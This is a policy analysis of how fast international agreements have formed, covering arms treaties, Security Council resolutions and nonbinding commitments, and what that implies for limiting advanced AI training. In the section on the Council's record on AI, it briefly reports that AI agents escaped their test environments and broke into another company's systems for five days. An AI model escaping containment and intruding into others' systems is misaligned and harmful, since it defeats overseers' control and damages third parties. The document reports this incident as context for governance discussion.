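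A serious AI incident could plausibly lead to a US–China channel for AI incidents, or a duty to report them, within five to ten months. That is shorter than even some fast takeoffs. A limit on training would be much harder to agree quickly, because governments would be giving up something valuable, would want to check on one another, and would have to decide who kept the lead and who shared in the profits. A bad enough scare might change how governments weigh those concerns, as the missile crisis helped to do for the Partial Test Ban.

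All of these agreements also came too late for the crises that prompted them, though they prepared governments for later ones. The hotline did not exist during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and the Early Notification Convention was adopted only after the Chernobyl accident. An agreement made in response to an AI incident would likewise help only if the incident happened well before the point of no return.

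### Crises that produced no agreement

The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions are famous partly because governments agreed to them quickly. Picking crises by the agreements that followed them will make crises seem more likely to lead to agreements than they are. One way to avoid this is to start with a complete list of crises of a given kind, then look at what governments did after each one.

Before COVID-19, WHO had declared five international emergencies under the 2005 International Health Regulations, for swine flu in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 and Ebola again in 2019. None of them led governments to open talks on a pandemic treaty or to rewrite the regulations' general rules, although the West African Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people and several expert panels recommended reforms afterwards. That epidemic did lead to new emergency funds. COVID-19, the sixth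 emergency and far larger than the others, was the only one that led to a treaty text.

Nuclear accidents have had a similar result. The March 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan is the only one besides Chernobyl to reach the top of the international scale for nuclear accidents. Governments approved an action plan on nuclear safety within about six months, but it was voluntary. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 safety convention that would have required countries to improve existing reactors. In February 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Rules for notifying other countries of accidents already existed, so the remaining proposals were the expensive ones.

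Agreements have also followed military incidents at different speeds. An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, and the two countries did not agree on rules for air encounters until 2015. Syria accepted the ban on chemical weapons within weeks of a nerve gas attack near Damascus in August 2013. But after Iraq killed thousands of people with gas at Halabja in March 1988, negotiators took another four and a half years to finish the ban.

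These lists are short and leave out crises that governments kept secret. They suggest that most shocks don't produce a binding agreement, and that even a shock on the scale of Fukushima may not produce one if the easy measures are already in place. So the five months after Chernobyl are better read as roughly the fastest that a large group of governments has managed than as the usual response to a disaster.

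A crisis can also slow diplomacy on other issues. COVID-19 delayed the fourth session of the High Seas Treaty conference by two years, to March 2022. The United States and Russia paused their New START inspections in March 2020 because of the virus. By the time they discussed starting again, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the inspections never resumed.

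## Why some negotiations are faster than others

The treaties described so far differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what made some of them quick. They are also an unusual sample, because most observers follow only a few large agreements, while Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, counts 500 that entered into force in 2013 alone. Comparing many agreements should help, but political scientists began doing so only recently. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) introduced data on 170 negotiations in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* and described systematic evidence on the subject as seriously lacking at the time.

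### More parties, longer talks

The clearest results come from trade. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average from the announcement of talks to a deal. They used a Cox model, a standard method for studying waiting times, to estimate how each feature of the talks changes the chance that negotiators will finish in a given month if they haven't already.

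In their main estimate, that chance is proportional to n^−0.64, where n is the number of parties. Doubling the number of parties cuts the chance by about 36%, and going from two parties to ten cuts it by almost two-thirds. Having parties from more than one region halves it. Richer countries and countries more open to trade finish sooner, but how much the parties already export to one another makes no measurable difference.

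Moser and Rose also list the rounds of global trade talks. In 1947, 23 countries finished in six months, while the round that ended in 1994 had 123 participants and took seven and a half years. But the rounds that began in 1955 and 1960 had only 26 participants each and took 16 and 22 months, so the number of countries doesn't fully explain the difference. The easiest tariff cuts probably came first. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, another statistical study, finds that deeper trade agreements take longer, and suggests that governments are more sensitive about terms that interfere with national policies.

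Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments eventually signed. If large groups not only negotiate more slowly but also fail more often, the study understates how much adding parties hinders agreement. Results from trade negotiations may also not apply to security negotiations. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, compared 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, security talks took longer and other talks took less time.

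### When every government has a veto

Each added party brings interests that the others have to accommodate and, if the talks run by consensus, a possible veto. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a given text, whatever the others do. Two governments would both accept it about 90% of the time, but 65 would all accept it only about 4% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the true odds would be better. Still, negotiators have to keep revising the text until the last objector agrees, so the most reluctant government determines how long the talks take.

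The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and works by consensus. In December 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. The conference agreed on a mandate in March 1995 and set up a negotiating committee in August 1998, which met for only a few weeks. The talks then stalled for a decade over verification and whether to discuss weapons in space at the same time. In May 2009 the members adopted a program of work that included negotiations, but Pakistan prevented them from carrying it out. Pakistan fears that ending new production would leave India with a permanently larger stock.

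The consensus rule may not be the only cause of the delay. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have said they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, so they have had little reason to press hard for a treaty. The treaty's supporters could negotiate somewhere else, but a treaty without Pakistan and India would leave out two of the countries whose production it is most meant to stop.

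European Union governments decide some matters unanimously and others by a qualified majority, so researchers can study how voting rules affect speed. Golub (2007) found that majority voting sped up the most important types of EU legislation. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, argue that the possibility of being outvoted matters more than the number of votes. However, *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, which covers all the Council's legislative decisions from 2005 to 2011, concludes that real cases vary too little to isolate the effect of changing the voting rule. Also, an outvoted EU member is still bound by the law, whereas a country outvoted on a treaty can stay out of it.

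### Going around the veto

Four groups of governments that wanted arms treaties bypassed the consensus rule. The dates below are the ones histories of these treaties usually give.

| Treaty | Proposal | Start of talks | Signature | Entry into force | First required report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material treaty | December 1993 | August 1998, briefly | None | None | None |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | October 1996 (treaty conference September 1997) | December 1997 | March 1999 | August 1999 |
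| Cluster munitions ban | November 2006 | February 2007 | December 2008 | August 2010 | January 2011 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | December 2006 | July 2010 (treaty conference July 2012) | June 2013 | December 2014 | December 2015 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | December 2016 | March 2017 | September 2017 | January 2021 | February 2021 |

The landmine ban began after consensus talks in Geneva had produced only restrictions on mines. At a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated. They completed the text in Oslo in under three weeks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a long delay before the ban applied. The other governments refused, and the United States didn't sign. In a consensus forum, it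 could have kept the talks going until it got its exception or the others gave up. In Ottawa, 122 countries signed on schedule, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The agreement took 21 months from the first conference to signature.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, is the closest thing to a controlled test of consensus against majority voting, because governments considered the same text under both rules. The United States had insisted on consensus, and a first conference failed in July 2012 when it and several other countries asked for more time. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text at a second conference on 28 March 2013. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The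 vote saved time because the drafting was already done and the treaty could work without the three objectors.

### What speed cost

Negotiators wrote the nuclear weapons ban in about four weeks of meetings, and it opened for signature less than six months after talks began. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined.

| Treaty | Talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Important states outside |
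|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | 14 months | 1 year 3 months | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions ban | 1 year 9 months | 1 year 8 months | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 2 years 11 months | 1 year 7 months | United States, Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 6 months | 3 years 4 months | All nine nuclear-armed states |

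A treaty can still do some good without the most important states. A country that clears its own minefields protects its own people even if Russia stays out of the treaty, and members of the landmine ban have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But members may leave a treaty that a rival has not joined. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia.

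A limit on training advanced AI would be much less useful than the landmine ban if the leading countries stayed out. If 120 governments promised not to build superintelligence while the United States and China continued, those 120 countries would be in almost as much danger as before. A fast treaty among willing countries could set a standard or put some pressure on the others, but it wouldn't stop a takeoff.

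Governments can set demanding terms for a treaty's entry into force to try to ensure that the important states join. Diallo, whose main case is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, argues that they choose the highest thresholds where free riders are the greatest threat. But demanding terms can restore a state's veto after the text is adopted. India blocked the test ban text in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, and other governments adopted it in the General Assembly a few weeks later. The treaty still cannot take effect until India and certain other states ratify it.

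Low ratification thresholds don't guarantee speed either. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 29 intellectual property treaties that required eight ratifications on average and took a median of about three and a half years to enter into force. Another 21 treaties, mostly on other subjects, required 22 ratifications on average but took a median of under two years. These treaties are not a random sample, but they suggest that how much governments want a treaty can matter more than the number of ratifications it needs.

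### Two parties who are rivals

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them could cover most of the problem. But having fewer parties does not always make negotiations faster.

The nine arms treaties compared earlier don't support that hope. Four of them had only two parties, and took about 1, 2½, 6 and 9 years from first talks to signature. The median is a little over four years both for those four and for the five treaties with more parties. The two-party treaties were faster only after signature. Three of the four took effect within ten months of signature, as did the Partial Test Ban, which needed only three ratifications. None of the treaties that needed many ratifications took effect in less than 20 months. Nine treaties are too few to prove much, but among rivals, having few parties seems to speed up ratification more than bargaining.

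*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that when two governments expect to deal with each other far into the future, an agreement is easier to enforce but can take longer to reach. They have to choose one agreement from many possible versions. Both may prefer any of these to no deal, but each will have its own favorite, so each can refuse the current offer and put up with the harm from delay, hoping that the other will give in first. Holding out is more attractive if the deal will last, because the winner will enjoy better terms for longer.

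Governments have little reason to bargain seriously until they can detect cheating, but once they can, they expect the deal to hold and may therefore fight harder over its terms. Fearon gives SALT I as an example. Satellites had largely solved the monitoring problem, and the main obstacles were which missiles to count and how many each side could keep. Earlier in the Cold War, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw an advantage in waiting. He argued in a June 1955 memo that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military production indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up the resulting bargaining power without getting enough in return.

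A government that leads in AI could reason like Dulles, especially if it expects its lead to grow during a takeoff. The other side would have a reason to settle quickly, but might not trust a deal that left it permanently behind. Both would see delay as harmful only if both thought the takeoff itself was dangerous. In that case, a fast takeoff might make them negotiate faster. Fearon notes that negotiators in the global trade talks mostly ignored deadlines they set themselves, but made key concessions in 1967 just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. An approaching point of no return would also be a real deadline, although the two governments might disagree about when it would come.

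Negotiators can lower the stakes by making an agreement temporary. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tests Fearon's idea on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or an otherwise short expected life. Time limits are also common, appearing in more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones in Koremenos's own random sample.

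Adding an end date to a difficult treaty wouldn't necessarily halve the time needed to negotiate it, because governments choose when to use one. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that they use end dates more often when the future is uncertain. Minor agreements might also be short-lived and easy to negotiate. A one-year limit on training runs, renewable by consent, still seems likely to be quicker to agree on than a permanent one. But if a year could decide who reached superintelligence first, governments would have reason to bargain hard even over a temporary deal.

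### Ratification between rivals

After a bilateral treaty is signed, the slower of the two countries determines when it takes effect. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) covers 2,595 bilateral investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007. These treaties are very similar, which makes the effect of differences between countries easier to see. About half took effect within two years, but a quarter of all those signed were still not in force at the end of 2005.

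Treaties took much longer to enter into force when a legislature had to approve them. Where neither country needed legislative approval, the model predicts that almost all treaties would be in force within five years. Where one country needed a majority in both houses, it predicts that about half would be. The United States is in the most demanding category because its Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote.

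Political distance also mattered. Pairs of countries that voted most alike at the UN are predicted to complete ratification within 20 months, while pairs with a below-average match are predicted to take about 40 months to reach the same rate. Russia and the United States signed an investment treaty in 1992. The US Senate approved it quickly, but it stalled in the Russian parliament, where the oil lobby was among its opponents, and Russia still hadn't ratified it almost twenty years later.

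Investment treaties are a weak guide to how long a treaty would take in an emergency, because few leaders would risk much to get an investment treaty ratified. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow usually took effect faster. But an AI treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a president whose party held a narrow majority there would need votes from the other party.

### Who else would have to be there

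An agreement between the United States and China alone might not be enough, because companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make essential chips or the machines that produce them. If Moser and Rose's estimate applied, going from two parties to six would halve the chance of finishing in any given month. The real effect might be smaller, since all four already work closely with the United States, which could consult them without making them parties to the negotiations.

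Taiwan is a harder problem because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China regards it as a province and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. Governments have worked around this before by admitting Taiwan to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory and to some fisheries bodies as a "fishing entity". For AI, the United States and China could instead agree to limit what their own companies buy, without mentioning Taiwan's factories in the text.

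## Binding resolutions of the UN Security Council

A binding resolution of the UN Security Council applies to all 193 UN members from the day the Council adopts it. Unlike a treaty, it needs no signature or ratification. The Council ordered every country to act against terrorist financing 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2013 it ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons 37 days after a nerve gas attack near Damascus. The Council could act as quickly on AI, but only if neither the United States nor China used its veto.

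### How a resolution binds everyone

When countries join the UN, they agree in Article 25 of its Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so they consent in advance to decisions they may have no part in making. Under Article 103, their Charter duties override their duties under any other treaty.

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions and other measures short of force, or authorize force.

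The Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. An abstention doesn't count as a veto. The veto also doesn't apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, so the Council can discuss a subject that a permanent member would never let it regulate.

For these resolutions, adoption takes the place of both signature and entry into force, so the usual five dates need adjusting. Most of the dates in this table and the next are the ones that histories of these events give.

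| Resolution | Proposal | Start of talks | Adoption | First required report or inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1373 (terrorist financing) | September 2001 | September 2001 | 28 September 2001 | December 2001 |
| 1540 (weapons of mass destruction) | September 2003 | Late 2003 | 28 April 2004 | October 2004 |
| 2118 (Syria's chemical weapons) | September 2013 | September 2013 | 27 September 2013 | October 2013 |

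### Terrorist financing in 17 days

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* begins its list of orders with the words "Decides that all States shall". It required governments to criminalize the funding of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny terrorists safe haven. The Council adopted it unanimously in a meeting that lasted about five minutes.

Much of the text of Resolution 1373 came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which needed 22 ratifications and had only four at the time of the September 11 attacks. The Council made the core of the treaty binding on all countries before the treaty was in force. It also left out a definition of terrorism, which governments had never been able to agree on. That saved time, but it let each government decide whom the new laws covered, and some used them against political opponents. A resolution that told countries to prevent "dangerous"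 AI training without defining it would have the same weakness.

The Council set up a committee of all its members to monitor compliance. Countries had 90 days to report what they had done, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Every UN member had sent a report within about two years, an unusually good record. But many countries lacked the laws, staff or banking supervision to comply, and in 2004 the Council gave the committee a body of experts to help. In 2015 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, found that nearly all of the 194 jurisdictions it reviewed had made terrorist financing a crime, but only about one in six had ever convicted anyone of it.

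### Weapons of mass destruction in seven months

President Bush proposed what became Resolution 1540 in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2003. Existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly restricted governments, and Bush wanted every country to also keep such weapons from terrorists and smugglers. The discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology abroad made this gap in the treaties hard to ignore. The five permanent members spent months agreeing on a draft before giving it to the other ten members in March 2004, and the Council adopted the final version unanimously five weeks later.

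The resolution requires countries to make it illegal for anyone outside government to make, acquire or transport these weapons. They must also secure dangerous materials and control exports. First reports were due within six months, and only about a third of countries met the deadline. By the time of a 2016 review, all but 17 had reported at least once. But the review also found that 12 years after the resolution became binding, countries had put in place only about half of the measures that the committee tracks.

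A resolution removes the wait for ratification, but governments still need time to pass laws and enforce them. That delay might matter less for AI than it did for terrorist financing, which can pass through a bank almost anywhere. A limit on the largest training runs would depend mainly on the few countries with enough advanced chips. If better algorithms later let smaller data centers produce equally dangerous systems, slow implementation in other countries would become a bigger problem.

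### Syria, day by day

The disarming of Syria is the fastest case in which a Council decision led to inspectors on the ground.

| Date | Days after the attack | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2013 | 0 | Rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, kill hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus |
| 9 September | 19 | Russia proposes that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria welcomes the idea |
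| 14 September | 24 | The United States and Russia agree on a framework, and Syria submits its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 27 September | 37 | The OPCW approves a timetable, and the Security Council adopts Resolution 2118 a few hours later |
| 1 October | 41 | The first inspectors reach Damascus |
| 6 October | 46 | Destruction begins |
| 31 October | 71 | The OPCW announces that all declared production equipment is unusable |
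| 7 January 2014 | 139 | The first chemicals leave by sea |
| 23 June 2014 | 306 | The last declared chemicals leave |

The United States was preparing to bomb Syria in response to the attack, and Russia wanted to protect its ally. After three days of talks in Geneva, the two countries agreed on a plan to remove or destroy the whole arsenal by mid-2014. Syria agreed to apply the convention provisionally during the 30 days before it took effect there. The convention would normally have given a new member years to destroy its weapons.

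Resolution 2118 ordered Syria to cooperate and to give inspectors immediate access. Russia resisted invoking Chapter VII for these orders, so the resolution relied instead on the general duty to carry out Council decisions and warned that the Council would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria disobeyed.

The speed also depended on the OPCW, which already had trained inspectors and 16 years of experience. Smashing production equipment was relatively quick, but moving about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals through a civil war took much longer, and Syria missed several deadlines. Other countries then destroyed the chemicals, some of them aboard an American ship, and did not finish until January 2016.

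But Syria hadn't declared everything. International investigators concluded that government forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015 and sarin in April 2017. Acting on the warning in Resolution 2118 would have needed another Security Council vote. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the chemical attacks, and later that year Russia blocked renewal of the investigators' mandate.

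Inspectors found much of what was missing only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that a team sent in May 2026 found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs that August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such destruction since 2014. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reports that Syria announced it had destroyed a first chemical missile in late November.

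The operation therefore took ten weeks for the declared equipment, ten months for the declared chemicals and more than 13 years for the whole program. It still removed a large arsenal from a war zone within a year. For AI, the comparable danger would be a hidden data center. Quick inspections of declared data centers would be useful, but they wouldn't show that all of them had been declared.

### Whether the Council may legislate for the world

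Resolutions 1373 and 1540 set general rules for every country with no end date, much as a treaty would, whereas sanctions on one country respond to a particular situation and end when it is resolved. Some governments and international lawyers objected that the Charter had never given the Council the power to make such rules. They read Article 39 as letting the Council deal with a specific threat, and argued that general law needs the consent of the states that have to obey it. Otherwise, 15 governments could write rules for the other 178, and the five with vetoes could block any rule that constrained them. India and Pakistan raised versions of this objection during the debate on Resolution 1540, though Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favor after changes to the text.

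Defenders reply that Article 39 does not require a threat to come from a single country or event. Smugglers will use whichever country has the weakest laws, so a measure that covers only some countries may fail. States also agreed to be bound when they joined the UN. In 1995, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Council had itself created, held that the measures listed in the Charter were only examples and that the Council had wide discretion in choosing others.

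The defenders seem to have the stronger legal argument, at least in practice. Countries submitted their reports, no court regularly reviews Council decisions, and in 2014 the Council again set general rules, this time on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. The objection about fairness is harder to answer. A resolution that barred other countries from training advanced AI but left the American and Chinese companies free to do so would probably be legal, but governments might be slow to enforce it.

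### What the vetoes mean for AI

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council could declare advanced AI a threat to the peace if enough of its members wanted to. It did this in September 2014 for the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which was neither a weapon nor an attack. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the meaning of Article 39 for AI among the questions that remain underdeveloped.

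The larger obstacle is the vote, because the United States and China can each veto a limit on AI. Even if both accepted a limit and later broke it, each could veto the Council's response, so a resolution can't replace an agreement between them.

The Security Council could quickly extend an existing agreement to other countries. It adopted Resolution 2118, on Syria's chemical weapons, 13 days after the US–Russian framework. In July 2015 it took six days to endorse a deal on Iran's nuclear program that seven countries and the European Union had negotiated. If the United States and China agreed on a limit on AI, a resolution could oblige every UN member to apply it within a week or two, provided that Russia, Britain and France did not veto it and at least seven other Council members voted with the United States and China. Almost any takeoff would last longer than that. The resolution would not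 bind Taiwan in the ordinary way, because Taiwan is not a UN member.

The Iran deal also included a way around the veto. Any of several parties could start a 30-day countdown, after which the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, although Russia and China disputed the result. A similar rule could impose automatic penalties for breaking an AI limit. The United States and China might accept such a rule for other countries, but it is hard to imagine either accepting it for itself.

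Governments would also have to implement a resolution domestically. A 1945 American law lets the president carry out sanctions ordered by the Council without new legislation, but it covers dealings with foreign countries, so it would help much more with blocking chip exports than with stopping a training run in Texas.

### The Council's record on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organized a third in September 2025. At that meeting the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In December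 2025 France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the statement's careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

On 23 September 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. That July, agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and spent five days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The heads of both companies addressed the Council, along with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

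France argued that the Council should deal with AI because it makes knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to get. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). China's ambassador wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). Russia wanted each country to decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). So at least two of the five permanent members opposed the kind of rules a binding resolution would contain. China was friendlier to the UN, but accepting limits on its own companies would be much harder than supporting a UN role.

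The Council has continued to discuss AI since then. An informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and the Council held an open debate six days later. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called at the debate for common methods of verifying AI risks and said the Council had a "special duty" to keep technological competition from destabilizing peace. None of these meetings produced a binding decision on AI.

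The Council might start with the proposals Amodei made in September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Resolution 1540 already requires countries to keep such weapons out of private hands, whatever tools people use to make them. The Council could add duties for AI companies, perhaps to test their models for this risk, without asking the United States or China to give up much.

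## Agreements that avoid or precede ratification

Governments can avoid the wait for ratification without going through the Security Council. They can make a legally non-binding political commitment, make a binding agreement that their own laws let the executive conclude more easily than a treaty, or apply a treaty provisionally before ratifying it. These routes have sometimes been very fast. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced, eight days apart, that they would withdraw thousands of nuclear weapons, and the United States finished its withdrawals nine months later. The Iran nuclear deal also avoided a ratification vote in the US Senate, but took more than two years to go from an interim deal to full implementation.

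| Agreement | Proposal | Start of talks | Agreed | Took effect | First inspection or other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT (trade rules) | December 1945 | October 1946 (tariff talks April 1947) | October 1947 | January 1948, provisionally | No inspections; complaints by other members |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | September 1991 | None | September and October 1991 | At once | None |
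| Proliferation Security Initiative | May 2003 | June 2003 | September 2003 | September 2003 | None |
| Iran interim deal | March 2013 | March 2013, in secret (formal talks October 2013) | November 2013 | January 2014 | January 2014 |
| Iran nuclear deal | November 2013 | February 2014 | July 2015 | January 2016 | January 2016 |

Most of these dates, and of those below, are the ones that histories of the agreements usually give.

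### What the law allows

A government that breaks a political commitment faces no legal consequences. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) explains that the US executive branch believes it can make such commitments on practically any topic without asking Congress. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran deal wasn't a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". The voluntary commitments that governments and companies have made on AI since 2023 are also not legally binding.

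A political commitment doesn't change domestic law, so it works best when leaders promise what they already have the power to do. A president can order the armed forces to move warheads, and American statutes let President Obama waive many of the sanctions on Iran. It is much less clear which statute would let a president stop a private company's training run.

International law treats an *executive agreement* as a binding treaty, but American law requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate only for what the Constitution calls treaties. Congress can authorize or approve an executive agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did for SALT I in 1972. An earlier treaty can also authorize one, or the president can rely on constitutional powers alone. Most commentators think those powers cover only limited matters, such as recognizing governments and settling claims. Obama brought the United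 States into the Paris Agreement by executive agreement.

An executive agreement on AI would probably need legislation if it restricted private companies. A 1961 law also bars the president from committing the country to limit its armaments except by treaty or with authorization from Congress, and lawyers could argue about whether the law covers military AI. Legislation needs a simple majority in both houses, but opponents in the Senate can usually block it unless 60 senators vote to end debate. That is only seven fewer votes than a treaty needs if every senator votes.

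Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for it or they agree to it in some other way. The United Nations' *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) restates this rule. Provisional application creates real obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments, in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos because it had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally.

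### The American move away from treaties

American presidents now send the Senate very few treaties. They also make fewer executive agreements than they used to, according to figures collected by Bradley and colleagues.

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate | Executive agreements per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | About 23 a year | 257 |
| George W. Bush | About 12 a year | 230 |
| Obama | About 5 a year | 148 |
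| Trump, first term | 5 in three and a half years | 68 to 108 |
| Biden | 3 in the first two years | 62 to 75 |

The executive agreements in the last two rows come from an incomplete State Department series, so the recent fall may be smaller than it looks.

Nonbinding agreements have become more common over the same period. Bradley and colleagues built two databases containing more than 3,000 of them, partly by suing government departments for copies. About a fifth of the more formal ones provided for inspections, though many of those presumably concerned food, drugs or financial firms. Nonbinding agreements are easy to confuse with binding ones. The word "shall" appeared in 45% of the more formal ones, although the State Department advises against using it because it suggests a legal duty. The United States regarded the 2015 Iran deal as nonbinding, while Iran insisted it was binding.

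Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report significant nonbinding agreements to Congress as well as binding ones. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit for Congress, counts 311 agreements of both kinds reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Of these, 88 were nonbinding, according to Hollis's *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026). The true share of nonbinding agreements is probably higher, because the Defense Department doesn't have to report its own, and a government lawyer told Bradley and colleagues that the department makes "many hundreds and hundreds" each year.

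### Nuclear withdrawals by announcement

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges than the missiles covered by START I. It would also remove tactical weapons from its ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and on 5 October President Gorbachev announced similar steps. These pledges, and those President Yeltsin of Russia added the following January, are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

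American bombers came off alert within a day of Bush's speech. In his *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative* of 2 July 1992, Bush reported that all the planned withdrawals were complete, although many of the weapons had yet to be destroyed. The last Soviet tactical nuclear weapons outside Russia had left Ukraine that May. NTI estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service, the deepest nuclear reductions so far.

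Bush could move quickly because he wanted the reductions whether or not Moscow matched them. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* cites his concern about the Kremlin's control of its arsenal. The Soviet military had also started removing tactical weapons from most of the republics before Bush spoke, so some of the change would have happened anyway. An AI company has more reason to keep its leading model than the United States had to keep its nuclear artillery shells.

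Nobody verified the withdrawals under the initiatives. Sokov and Potter point out in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that Gorbachev's reply also proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty, but the United States wasn't prepared to begin them. American officials later accused Russia of keeping some weapons it had promised to eliminate, but had no inspections to settle the question. The initiatives never formally ended, but in 2023 Russia announced that it was stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus again.

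### Fourteen weeks to agree on stopping ships

In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, then had to let it go because they had no legal grounds to seize the cargo. President George W. Bush proposed the Proliferation Security Initiative in a speech in Kraków on 31 May 2003. On 4 September, eleven countries agreed on principles for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction and their parts.

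Under the principles, members promised to use the powers they had, share intelligence and improve their laws, but governments gained no new powers to board ships. The initiative has no headquarters and no inspectors to check on its members. Members held their first naval exercise within weeks, and in October Germany and Italy diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, although American officials have disagreed about how much the initiative contributed. The United States later signed binding agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries that register many ships, which made it easier to board those ships.

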